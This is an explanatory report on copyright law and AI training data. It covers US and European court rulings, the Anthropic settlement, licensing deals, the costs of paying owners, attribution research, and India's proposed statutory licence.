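In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but warned that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders". He reasoned that a model trained on books could "flood the market with competing works". Suppose readers buy 1,000 romance novels a month from human writers, and those sales fall to 800 after people start publishing cheap romances written by a model. Chhabria would count the 200 lost sales as a harm he called market dilution, even if the new books copied no plots or sentences. Meta won because the authors who sued had barely raised this argument and had no evidence for it.

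Alsup had rejected much the same complaint, likening it to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well will lead to competing books. Chhabria thought the comparison was a poor one because one person with a model can produce far more books than schoolchildren could.

The authors who sued said that unlicensed training had cost them the fees a developer would otherwise have paid. Both judges refused to count those fees, because owners can charge for training only if the law requires permission, and that was the question the judges had to decide. Each judge also limited his decision to the evidence in his case, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) noted, so other judges remain free to disagree.

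### What Anthropic paid $1.5 billion for

Anthropic had won on training but still faced a trial over its pirated library. In July 2025 Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of everyone whose books the company had taken from the pirate sites Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. US law sets minimum damages of $750 for each infringed work and allows up to $150,000 if the infringer acted wilfully. With about 482,000 books in the case, Anthropic could have owed from $362 million to more than $72 billion. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, according to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026).

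To qualify, a book had to be among the files Anthropic downloaded from those two sites and have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. Its owner must also have registered the copyright in the United States within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. These conditions and the many duplicates reduced seven million files to 482,000 works. Many foreign and self-published authors had never registered their copyrights, so they received nothing, much as songwriters missing from the Copyright Office's records can't collect the statutory royalty on a vinyl record.

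The fund comes to about $3,100 a book before lawyers' fees and costs. For most trade books, the author and publisher split the money equally unless their contract says otherwise, so the author's share is about $1,550 before those deductions.

In return, the owners gave up their claims over what Anthropic had done with the listed books up to August 25, 2025, but not claims over Claude's output. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models. It gained no right to train on the books in future. By contrast, producers who paid for samples they had already released could usually go on selling the record.

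Anthropic paid $3,100 per book for having pirated the books, not for training on them, and the amount reflects the high damages the law allows. Under Alsup's ruling, the company could have lawfully trained on a second-hand copy that it bought for a few dollars and scanned. Even so, Mills writes that people in later cases already cite the figure as a benchmark. Prices for music samples rose in a similar way once owners learned what others had received.

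Other copyright owners have since looked for similar evidence of how developers got their copies. In January 2026, Universal's publishing arm and other music publishers sued Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs that they say it pirated. In October, Canadian news publishers sued the company, accusing it of scraping their websites against the terms of use and getting around technical barriers. These owners may win even if courts decide that training itself is fair use.

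### The first appeals court decision

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled for the copyright owner in the first federal appeal over AI training and fair use, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. The opinion, by Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each decision. Ross, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from those decisions. It first asked to license Westlaw's material, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross meant to compete with it. The trial judge ruled against Ross in 2025, as Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* describes, and the Third Circuit upheld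 the ruling.

After the refusal, Ross hired a company to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, which the writers graded from "great" to "irrelevant". They based many of the questions on headnotes, and the passage they graded "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to that headnote. Ross then trained its software on the memos to recognise good answers, but its customers never saw the headnotes. The trial judge compared the texts and found that the writers had clearly copied 2,243 headnotes.

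The appeals judges considered Ross's use of Westlaw's summaries to train its AI "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). They treated the training as one step toward a rival product that did the same job as Westlaw. Ross advertised against Westlaw, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched to Ross.

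They also counted harm to the market for licensing training data, which Alsup and Chhabria had refused to consider. The market for licensing headnotes for this purpose was "rapidly developing", they wrote, and Thomson Reuters already trained its own software on them. The judges also relied on Ross's similar purpose and its direct competition with Westlaw, so Mills goes too far in taking the decision to mean that training is never fair use where such a market exists or is emerging. But if other courts agree that harm to this market counts, every licence a developer buys will help copyright owners show that the market exists.

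The judges stressed that Ross's software could only return existing passages and was "not a generative AI". Copyright lawyers still expect other parties to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. That reasoning would probably hurt a music generator more than a general chatbot. A company that trains on songs to sell songs serves much the same customers as the songs' owners, whereas using a chatbot to correct an email does not replace buying a novel.

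### The government takes the developers' side

The largest pending dispute is in New York, where a single judge is handling the lawsuits that The New York Times, other publishers and many authors have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Times says OpenAI's models can reproduce parts of its articles and OpenAI's products draw readers away. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times wants the judge to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, rather than the recent trial-court rulings.

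OpenAI has had some success before trial. It says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the judge dismissed some of the claims in August 2026, and that the owners withdrew an important study that autumn after OpenAI showed that their lawyers had paid for it without disclosing this.

On September 1, 2026, the Trump administration sided with OpenAI in court. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) urges the judge to treat training and output as separate uses. The Second Circuit took that approach when it approved Google's book search in 2015. It considered the search tool, the short excerpts and the libraries' digital copies separately. On this view, training copies do not compete with anything, because the public never sees them. If the model later reproduces an article, the owner can sue over that. The law professor Matthew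 Sag says the government's conclusion depends on separating training from output.

The government's lawyers reject market dilution for the same reason. Copyright protects a writer's words, not a genre, so in their view a writer who loses sales to books that copy nothing has suffered no harm the law recognises. They point out that Joan Didion taught herself to write by typing out Hemingway's stories, and argue that under Chhabria's theory she would have owed him money for every book she published.

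The example shows why the amount of output matters. Hemingway lost few readers to Didion, who could write only one book at a time. In fair use cases, courts also consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. If everyone trained models on novels, the total effect on novelists could be large even though no single novel contributed much. The government accepts that widespread copying can count against fair use, but only if the results resemble the original works closely enough to replace them. The New York judge will therefore first have to decide whether dilution counts at all, before anyone measures it.

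In its filing, the Department of Justice also warns that only the largest technology companies could afford licences, and that most of the fees would go to old media companies with large archives. The deals that developers have signed so far are consistent with both fears. But the department takes no position on whether a licensing system could work, and notes that the President has encouraged Congress to consider collective licensing. It adds that publishers could sell access to paywalled or up-to-the-minute material even if training were free. If so, many existing deals are weak evidence of whether developers would pay for permission to train. The judge does not have to follow the government's advice.

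### Lyrics in Munich, dolphins in Luxembourg

European judges have focused on what the law's exceptions for text and data mining allow. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters, against OpenAI. GEMA had shown that simple requests led ChatGPT to reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The judges held that a model that has memorised a lyric contains a copy of it. They reasoned that the mining exception can cover copies a developer makes to analyse a work, but not lyrics that stay in the model afterwards. They also held OpenAI responsible for the output, rather than the users who typed the requests. OpenAI could appeal, and the decision does not bind courts in other countries.

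The first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court comes from Hungary. Like Company, a publisher of news websites, sued Google after its Gemini chatbot summarised an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. On November 3, 2026, an Advocate General, a senior lawyer who advises the court, gave an opinion on the case. The judges often follow such opinions but don't have to.

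Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He discussed them anyway but warned that he was sometimes giving a "provisional view only". In his view, training does involve copying, but the mining exception can cover it without conflicting with the normal sale of works or unreasonably harming their owners. If the court eventually agrees, European developers will need permission only from owners who have reserved their rights. Such a ruling would reject the main argument of Stober and Dornis, that the exception doesn't fit generative training.

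EU law gives press publishers a separate right over online uses of their articles. Szpunar concluded that this right doesn't cover training, but does cover a chatbot's retrieval of articles to answer questions. A European newspaper could therefore have a claim to payment when a chatbot retrieves its current articles, but not for older articles in the training data. Gemini searches the web and uses the pages it finds to write an answer, and he thought it had presumably used Like Company's articles in this way. The copies made during retrieval may need permission, depending on how the system works.

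The Munich and Luxembourg cases are compatible, because a developer may be free to train on a lyric and still infringe if the model memorizes it.

### What publishers and platforms sell

A developer that signs a deal with an owner may be buying permission to train, access to material that competitors can't easily copy, or permission to show that material to users. Many contracts combine these for a single price, and the companies rarely publish the terms. The prices in the table come mostly from press reports.

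| Agreement | What the developer gets | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins and an unnamed technology company (2024) | Training on selected non-fiction books for three years | $5,000 a book |
| News Corp and OpenAI (2024) | Current and archived articles, both to display in answers and to improve its products | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services |
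| The New York Times and Amazon (2025) | Training, and display of summaries and short excerpts | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Reddit and Google (2024) | A live feed of users' posts, which Google may use for training | About $60 million a year |

The HarperCollins deal comes closest to a pure licence for training. The publisher asked each author for consent and offered to split the $5,000 equally, so an author who agreed would get $2,500 for a three-year licence. Anthropic's settlement pays about $1,550 for a pirated book, but that money compensates for past piracy, not future use.

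News deals are harder to interpret because one payment can cover both training and access to current articles, which a chatbot needs to answer questions about events that happened after it was trained. Outsiders can't tell how the money is divided. Suppose a newspaper receives $20 million a year. If $15 million pays for current articles and the right to quote them, a ruling that training is fair use would put only the other $5 million at risk. If $15 million pays for training instead, the newspaper could lose that much a year when it renews the contract.

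The AI search company Perplexity has paid publishers only for displaying their work. Under a programme it started in 2024, a publisher receives part of the advertising revenue when Perplexity uses the publisher's work in an answer. These payments resemble the royalty on a cover song because each one is for an identifiable use of a particular work.

Reddit sells access to its users' posts. The users keep the copyright but give Reddit a broad licence to use the posts and pass them on. Google pays Reddit, and the people who wrote the posts get nothing, much as Clyde Stubblefield got nothing from the samples of his drumming. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had broken the website's terms of use, not that it had infringed copyright. Whatever the courts decide about fair use, Reddit can sell a reliable feed of posts and try to block anyone who doesn't pay.

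### The record labels settle

The music industry's dispute has most closely followed the pattern of sampling. In June 2024, Universal, Sony and Warner, the three major record companies, sued Suno and Udio, two start-ups that generate songs. They asked for up to $150,000 for each recording the start-ups had copied. Suno argued that training on music from the open internet was fair use. In September 2025, the labels added a claim that Suno had ripped songs from YouTube by breaking its copy protection, a claim they could win even if the training was lawful.

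Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Udio paid an undisclosed sum and agreed to build a new service for 2026, trained on licensed music. Customers would be able to make and play songs inside the service but not take them elsewhere. Udio switched off downloads immediately, then gave angry subscribers 48 hours to download the songs they had already made. Warner settled with Udio a few weeks later.

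Warner's November 2025 agreement with Suno was less restrictive. Suno promised to replace its models in 2026 with new ones trained under licence. Paying customers could still download songs, up to a monthly limit, while people with free accounts could only play and share them online. Warner said its artists and songwriters could choose whether to let users generate music with their names, voices or compositions. Universal and Sony did not join the settlement and continued their case against Suno.

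These agreements cover both training and what happens to the output. A song that can't leave Udio can't compete with Universal's recordings on Spotify. This helps prevent the dilution that Chhabria described, which a royalty set in advance by a panel of judges would not do. The labels bargained for control as well as money, just as the owner of a sample may ask to hear the new song before agreeing to a price.

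The same month, all three major labels licensed their recordings to Klay, a start-up that had sought permission before launching its music service. Like a musician who negotiates before recording an album, Klay had no finished product for the labels to block. Suno and Udio negotiated after building their models and attracting customers, when losing in court could have ended their businesses.

### How far the parallel with sampling goes

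In both industries, large companies settled before the law was clear because both sides had too much to lose. If Suno had won, every other developer would have known it could train on Warner's catalogue for free, while a loss could have bankrupted Suno. In a similar bargain in 1991, Warner's subsidiary was the one that paid, for Biz Markie's unlicensed sample.

No court has imposed a rule on training as strict as the Sixth Circuit's in *Bridgeport*, which forbade sampling even two unrecognisable seconds of guitar without a licence. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross, but only after weighing Ross's purpose and the effect on Westlaw's business. The Munich judges objected only to lyrics that ChatGPT could recite. An equivalent rule for training would require a licence for each of the millions of works in a dataset, including those that made no measurable difference to the model.

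The greatest practical difference between sampling and training is that training is much harder for an owner to detect. Fans can identify a two-second sample and list it on WhoSampled, whereas Like Company could not show that Google had trained on its articles. Unless a model reproduces a work, the owner usually has to rely on leaks, the developer's disclosures or court-ordered documents. The authors who sued Anthropic could identify 482,000 books because the company had kept the pirated files. A developer that deletes its sources, or never records them properly, is much harder to sue.

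Small owners also get their bargaining power differently. The owner of one sample can block an album's release, while one novelist has little leverage over an AI developer. Hundreds of thousands of authors suing together, however, could threaten Anthropic with ruinous damages. Their class action worked partly like a collective licence, since it set one price for every eligible book and paid owners who could never have negotiated alone. But it was a one-time settlement for past conduct, and it happened only because the books were pirated.

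Musicians outside the major labels have also tried to bargain by suing. In June 2025, while the majors were discussing licences with Suno and Udio, the country singer Tony Justice filed class actions against both companies on behalf of independent artists.

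## The cost of finding and paying the owners of training data

A licence costs more than its royalty because someone has to find the owner, agree on terms, track how developers use the work, and get the money to the right person. A statutory licence removes only the bargaining. A developer could train without asking permission, but whoever collected the royalties would still have to work out whom to pay and how much.

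The law professors Matthew Sag and Pamela Samuelson doubt that anyone can find and pay the owners of everything that goes into a large language model. Lawyers for publishers answer that developers need contracts with only a manageable number of companies. Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides counting different works.

### Sag's argument

Leading language models learn from trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most of that text comes from the open internet. Sag (2025) bases his argument in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* on that quantity. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens. Sag and Peter Yu calculated that The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce that many, which implies roughly 47 million tokens a year. Even then, the text would lack the variety that a general-purpose model needs.

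Few companies can license text in bulk. Condé Nast can offer The New Yorker, Vogue and Wired in one contract, which is much easier than bargaining with tens of thousands of writers. But Sag thinks such companies together hold too little text, and nobody actively manages the rights to most other works.

A single work adds almost nothing to a model, so it isn't worth the cost of a negotiation. A developer may want Condé Nast's whole archive, but its model would be about as good without any one article. Losing a million articles, though, could make the model much worse.

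Collective licensing would avoid separate negotiations, but Sag expects it to fail at distributing the money. The music society ASCAP can divide its income because it has data on which songs people play. Sag argues that nobody can reliably trace which works shaped a chatbot's answer, so an equivalent society for language models would have to split its money equally among everyone with a claim, including anyone who ever wrote a social media post. Most shares would be smaller than the cost of sending them. The society would end up paying only large owners, many of whom already have deals, or paying nobody. Sag compares such a scheme to a tax or the sale of indulgences.

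His argument applies to the leading language models, and he says that smaller or more specialised systems are weak evidence of what those models need. For the same reason, his argument may not apply to a music generator, which is a more specialised system. Rightsify thought a million songs might be enough for a commercial music generator, and the MLC's database already covers more than 54 million.

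### Finding the owners

Samuelson assessed whether collective licensing for training data is feasible in a 2026 paper in the journal PNAS. In a keynote talk, *Generative AI* (2025), she asked whom developers would get permission from, and whether that meant everybody in the world who had posted something online. Copyright covers any original work that someone writes down or records. That includes Reddit posts and photographs on Facebook, as she explained at an event reported in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Generative AI Is Terrific, But Is It Really Legal?* (2026).

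No register lists all the works in AI training data. In June 2026, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected in Techdirt to a California bill that would make developers keep a list of the registered works in their training data. He wrote that the U.S. Copyright Office has no machine-readable list even of registered works. Software companies can also register code without showing it to the public.

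Datasets often don't record who owns their contents. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets. Over 70% of them had gaps in their licence information, and where datasets did list licences, more than half of the entries were wrong.

Even when a book's author is known, it may be unclear whether the author or the publisher holds the right to license the book for AI training, because many authors signed their contracts before anyone thought of that use. Samuelson wondered whether someone would have to read every publishing contract to find out.

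Developers who negotiate can reduce this cost by leaving out any work whose owner they can't find, though they lose the data. Under a statutory licence, they can use the work immediately, and the body that collects the royalties has to find the owner. That body can wait for owners to come forward and search only for those who are owed enough to justify the search, but it may still fail to find them. Even in music, where services report every play, the MLC holds hundreds of millions of dollars that it hasn't been able to pay out.

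### How many contracts a developer would need

*Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* (Stratton, 2025) deals only with works by professionals, mainly books and journalism. Stratton used to be a lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, which has about 110 members. He notes that a licence from one publisher could cover more than 100,000 titles. By comparison, Books3, a pirated collection that large developers reportedly used for training, held about 190,000. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, had reached agreements on AI use with nearly 4,000 news publishers by December 2024, so one company can manage thousands of contracts.

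Stratton also cites a count of web addresses in two public datasets modelled on the text OpenAI used for an early language model. Fifteen news companies accounted for about 10% of the addresses in one and 12% in the other. Journalism probably makes up a larger share of these datasets than of the web as a whole, because their makers chose pages that Reddit users had linked to.

Other representatives of copyright owners take the same side. Roy Kaufman of the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences on behalf of publishers, called his contribution to the symposium *Past, Present and Future of Copyright Licensing* "Responsible AI Starts with Licensing". Writing for the Copyright Alliance, Kupferschmid (2026) made a similar case in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*. In *Licensing of Text for Generative AI*, Smith (2025) thinks the technology is too new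 for a standard licence and wants owners and developers to experiment with private deals.

Stratton uses the developers' statements against them. Meta told the Copyright Office that training data is "highly substitutable", and that a model works as well with or without any specific piece. If so, Stratton argues, failing to reach a deal with some owners won't harm any model. Sag uses the same point to show that single works aren't worth bargaining over. Both conclusions follow, but substitutability also weakens Stratton's claim that books and articles are the most prized data in language models, because owners of something easy to replace usually can't charge much for it.

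Stratton also argues that developers can afford to pay, since investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024. He quotes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as conceding that a multi-billion-dollar company might be able to pay, though the firm's main point was that smaller start-ups could not. Stratton finds this concern unconvincing, partly because new companies have begun to broker licences for smaller developers. Samuelson shares some of the concern, because if Congress required licences now, companies that had already trained their models without paying would have an advantage over newcomers.

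Sag and Stratton can both be right, because a library of professional books is tiny compared with the web. At about 130,000 tokens per book, 500,000 books contain 65 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the amount used to train Llama 3. Even if publishers licensed all of them, the developer would still need to get the other 99.6% elsewhere. Stratton leaves open how the law should treat amateur work.

His count of publishers may also understate how many people have to agree. In the HarperCollins deal, the developer signed one contract, but the publisher had to collect each author's consent. Platforms such as Reddit avoid this step through their terms of use.

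Private deals are cheap to arrange partly because the company that holds the collection usually keeps the money. Jia and colleagues examined 73 publicly known data deals and found only six that mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the material. The deals with published prices totaled $677.3 million. Only one of the six revenue-sharing deals had a public figure for the revenue involved, which was $2,500. Paying the creators would add much of the cost that these deals avoid.

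### Collective licences that owners choose to join

Voluntary collective licences reduce the need for bargaining without requiring a statute. In *Collective Management*, Gervais and Finlay (2026) argue that collecting societies are especially well placed to help owners earn money from AI. The Copyright Clearance Center sells a collective AI licence in the United States, and the Swedish music society STIM announced one in September 2025. Some web publishers and technologists have created Real Simple Licensing, which Public Knowledge describes in *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*. Publishers attach machine-readable terms to their content, and one organisation negotiates and collects royalties for them.

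These licences cover only the owners who join. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* points out that small and independent creators often don't know about such schemes or lack the time to enrol, and that the licences were still rare in the European Union in 2025. Samuelson doubts that the Copyright Clearance Center has the rights to license works on the scale developers need. It doesn't have the files, so developers go to publishers. Publishers and the Authors Guild think they would need an exemption from antitrust law to set prices together.

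An earlier attempt to include every owner without asking each one failed. When authors and publishers sued Google for scanning library books, the two sides proposed a settlement that would have let Google sell access to all the books except those whose owners opted out. Google would have paid $60 for each book and passed 63% of its revenue to a registry for the owners. The court rejected the deal. The Copyright Office later proposed a collective licence with a similar aim, and most respondents opposed it.

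A statutory licence would remove this problem by including every owner automatically. How much bargaining it saved would depend on whose works it covered. Developers could probably negotiate with 110 publishers, so a statute limited to those publishers' books would save little. A statute covering the open web would save far more, because nobody could negotiate with every owner there, but those owners would also be the hardest to pay.

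### Dividing $1 billion

Suppose developers pay $1 billion a year into a fund that gives every work an equal share, and that identifying an owner, checking the claim and sending the money costs $10.

| Works covered | Share per work | Payments | Cost of making them | Left for owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 books, each with a different owner | $2,000 | 500,000 | $5 million | $995 million |
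| 500 million works, each with a different owner | $2 | 500 million | $5 billion | Nothing |
| 500 million works, ten per owner | $2 | 50 million | $500 million | $500 million |

With 500,000 books, the fund spends half of one percent of its income on administration. With 500 million works, each with a different owner, administration would cost five times the fund's income. If each owner has ten of those works, the fund can pay everyone, but administration takes half its income and each owner gets $10.

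Sending owners their money costs less than finding them. According to Sag, ASCAP makes direct deposits of as little as $1 but doesn't write cheques for less than $100. A fund that paid $2 per work could therefore pay someone for a single work if it already knew who they were and where they banked. With a $100 minimum, it would pay only people with at least 50 works, so an amateur with 20 pictures would get nothing, while a photo agency with 10 million would collect $20 million.

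The MLC's budget gives a rough idea of the cost when owners are organised. In 2025 the MLC spent roughly 80 cents for each song in its database. At that rate, 500 million works would cost about $400 million a year. The real cost for training data would probably be higher, because music publishers register songs in bulk and streaming services report what people play, while most web pages have no register and no comparable reports.

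Samuelson wrote in her slides that "transaction costs would likely swamp payouts." In the talk, transcribed in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), she said that getting 50 cents or even $50 to everybody would be very expensive when billions of works are involved. In the $1 billion example, the fund could pay $50 each for 20 million works or 50 cents each for 2 billion. Her warning is convincing for the open web but not for a list of books. The Anthropic settlement's $3,100 a book, for instance, was enough to justify the cost of finding and paying the owners.

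A fund could also cut its costs by paying only those who apply. If the owners of 1% of the 500 million works came forward and shared the whole $1 billion, each work would earn $200. The other 99% of works would earn nothing, and companies with large catalogues would be the most likely to apply. The fund could also spend part of the money on institutions instead of individuals. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a proposal for the European Union, would reserve a fixed share for libraries, museums, public broadcasters and others that look after freely available material. The fund could distribute that share without tracing the owner of every web page.

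Copyright law gives a forum post and a novel the same basic protection, but a statute could limit payment to certain kinds of work. Samuelson doubts that every kind should receive the same treatment under fair use. She thinks AI threatens the market for visual artists' work more than the market for code that programmers have published for free. She is also unpersuaded by the argument that a developer who would have had to pay for copying a few works should pay nothing because it copied billions.

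### Dividing by length or by sample

Equal shares per work are easy to calculate, but they pay the same for a novel as for a one-line joke. Dividing the money by length avoids this. If the $1 billion covered all 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3, a 130,000-token novel would earn $8.67 and a 50-token post about a third of a cent. A year's output of The New York Times would earn about $3,200. Amazon reportedly pays the newspaper thousands of times more, though partly for display rights, so the newspaper would have a strong reason to stay out of the licensing scheme if it could.

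Sampling can reduce the cost of finding out what a dataset contains. Suppose auditors pick 10,000 documents at random and find that 1,000 came from news sites. They can be fairly confident that news makes up between 9.4% and 10.6% of the documents, and the fund can give news publishers about $100 million. The auditors need access to the dataset, but they don't have to identify the owner of everything in it.

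Sampling works for groups but not for individuals. If 500 million documents include five books by a particular novelist, a yearly sample of 10,000 would include one of them about once every 10,000 years. The fund could instead pay a society of novelists, which would have to divide the money by another measure, such as sales or library loans.

Some developers have agreed to their own payment formulas. The developers of GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, put half of its licence revenue into a pool for the owners of its training data and divide it according to use. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* warns that if the model can't compete, the owners will receive 50% of "next to nothing".

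### Paying for influence

Many owners would prefer payments that reflect how much their work contributed to a model's output. The most direct way to measure this would be to retrain the model without the work and compare the two versions. A fund covering 500,000 books would need 500,000 new models, and if Sag is right, most would be almost the same as the original.

Researchers have developed estimates that need less computation, based on the small adjustments that training makes to a model's weights. Attribution methods such as TRAK and LoGra calculate the adjustment that training on each passage would cause and compare it with the adjustment that training on the model's output would cause. If the two are similar, the passage gets credit for the output.

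A developer can lower these scores while still using the work. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 20 popular out-of-copyright books. They treated 15 as if their authors were owed money and the other five as free, then repeated the experiment with the books divided differently. For each point they checked in the model's output, they split the payment equally among the 1,000 highest-scoring passages. The 15 books initially earned 72 cents of each dollar, close to their 75% share of the 20 books.

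The researchers then trained the model further on the paid books. In some versions, they also made it partly "unlearn" the free ones.

| Version of the model | Authors' share of $1 under TRAK | Authors' share of $1 under LoGra | Next tokens predicted correctly in the authors' books | Outputs that another AI model matched to the right book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 cents | 72 cents | 68.1% | 67.4% |
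| More training on the authors' books | 65 cents | 67 cents | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| The same, with mild unlearning of free books | 47 cents | 61 cents | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| The same, with stronger unlearning of free books | 26 cents | 60 cents | 48.4% | 82.1% |

The authors earned less even though the model had become better at imitating them. These methods base credit on how much a passage adjusts the model, and a passage it has already learned well causes only a small further adjustment. They therefore tend to give more credit to text the model has learned poorly. A novelist could lose income because a developer had trained on the novel more thoroughly.

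With the largest cut, the model also became much worse at predicting the authors' text. A company selling a chatbot might not accept that just to save on royalties, and it would have little other reason to make its model forget free books. But extra training on valuable books is ordinary practice for developers. That training alone reduced the authors' income by 9.1% under TRAK and 6.9% under LoGra. The experiment used a very small model, so the losses could be larger or smaller in a commercial one.

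Attribution can also go wrong without manipulation. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026), a paper on music generators, describes earlier studies in which a few training items ranked among the most influential for almost any output. These were often unusual items that the model had trouble predicting. If a fund paid according to such scores, the owner of one unusual recording might be paid for thousands of unrelated songs. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) notes the same problem and concludes that a score may reflect the scoring method more than the song.

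Software can look for training songs that sound like the output, and its similarity rankings largely agree with those of human listeners. But two songs can sound alike because they belong to the same genre, and this method gives no credit to songs that influenced the model but don't sound like the output. The system can also log any music it uses to generate a particular song. This log resembles a list of samples on an album and doesn't measure what the model learned in training.

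Some developers of attribution methods advise against using the methods alone to decide payments. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) introduces a faster method but warns that its scores don't establish that anyone is entitled to compensation. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) proposes basing the form of each musician's contract on how accurately a platform can trace its output to that musician's work. By that reasoning, a flat fee would make sense where tracing is inaccurate, and a royalty on each output would make sense where it is accurate.

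The latest research supports Sag's claim that nobody can reliably trace a work's influence, but a training licence could instead set a payment for each work in the dataset, as long as developers keep accurate records and let someone check them. Negotiated deals need even less tracking. News Corp can accept a fixed sum for its whole archive without knowing which articles affected an answer, while a statutory fund would need a formula for everyone.

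## Proposed statutory licences for AI training

A statutory licence would replace thousands of negotiations with a few rules about which works developers may use, when they owe money and who receives it. An Indian government committee drew up the most complete official plan in December 2025. In Europe, a member of the European Parliament, an AI company and a think tank have each proposed one. None of these proposals has become law.

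### India's blanket licence

India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) oversees the country's copyright office. In February 2024, its parent ministry thought existing law was adequate and that developers needed permission for commercial uses outside the law's exceptions, according to SpicyIP's *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026). The department appointed a committee to reconsider the question in April 2025. DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025) reports that most committee members recommended letting developers train on any lawfully accessed work, with no right for owners to refuse. Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) calls this probably the most comprehensive attempt by a government to set up payment for training.

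Under one proposed licence, a company in Bengaluru could train a language model on Hindi novels, newspapers and song lyrics without the owners' permission, and would pay nothing during training. Once it earned money from the model, it would owe a percentage of its revenue to a new nonprofit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT). CRCAT's members would be copyright management organisations, one for each class of work. Each would pay the owners who had registered their works with it, including owners who were not its members. A government-appointed committee would set the percentage, and the courts could review it.

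India already has a statutory licence for broadcasters, but the committee thought the same arrangement would fail for training because developers would have to identify and pay millions of owners (Storyboard18, *DPIIT releases working paper on copyright and AI, proposes hybrid licensing model*). Under the new plan, a developer would make one payment and the societies would have to find the owners, which would be just as much work.

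The committee considered two ways of letting developers train for free. It rejected a blanket exception for text and data mining because creators would have no claim to payment. It also rejected an exception with an opt-out, as in the EU, because small creators often don't know they can opt out and can't check whether developers have obeyed. Copies of their work also circulate without the notice that reserves their rights. An opt-out would work only if developers disclosed everything they had trained on, and the committee worried that requiring this disclosure would hold developers back.

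Developers would still have to disclose some information about their training data, so that CRCAT could divide the money between categories such as books and music. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation, at a law school near Delhi, complains in its *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* that the committee did not make clear how much detail it wanted or what would happen to a developer that gave false information.

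The licence would also cover past training. A developer that had trained on copyrighted work and was earning money from the model would owe royalties based on its global revenue, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*. But the requirement of lawful access would apply only in future, because the committee wanted to leave past piracy to the courts. The Cyril Shroff Centre doubts that this is possible, since a judge could hardly find infringement if the new law had already licensed the training. A company in Anthropic's position, with millions of pirated books, might then owe the same percentage of revenue as a company that had bought every copy.

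### Objections from both sides

Nobody in the committee's consultations seems to have asked for this plan. Most technology companies wanted a blanket exception, and every content industry representative wanted voluntary licences. The Motion Picture Association, which represents Netflix and Paramount, asked for no change in the law, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

Nasscom, a technology industry association whose members include Google and Microsoft, was represented on the committee and formally dissented. It called the mandatory royalty a "tax or levy on innovation" and proposed letting developers mine anything they could lawfully access, for commercial purposes as well as research. Owners could keep public web pages out with a machine-readable notice and protect other material through contracts. This proposal is close to current EU law, which the committee had found too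 weak for small creators.

Business Standard's *India's Bold Proposal on AI & Copyright* noted that creators feared the official rate would undervalue their work and that they would lose control over it. The newspaper also warned that foreign owners might stop licensing material into India, which they could still do even if they couldn't refuse its use in training.

The law professor Arul George Scaria thinks most of the money would go to large music labels and publishers. Nobody can check this, because the committee published no estimate of the total or of who would receive it. But registration would favour companies with organised catalogues, as it does at the MLC. Scaria also finds the term "lawful access" too vague. For example, it is unclear whether an AI developer could train on articles downloaded from a law database whose subscription terms allow reading and downloading for personal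 use. The answer matters a great deal to a publisher that sells AI licences separately at a much higher price.

The Cyril Shroff Centre criticised the plan for not exempting developers with low revenue. If the rate were 2%, a start-up that earned $1 million and spent $5 million would still owe $20,000. Streaming services also pay on revenue rather than profit. But the Indian committee left the rate to be decided later, so a start-up can't yet work out what it would owe.

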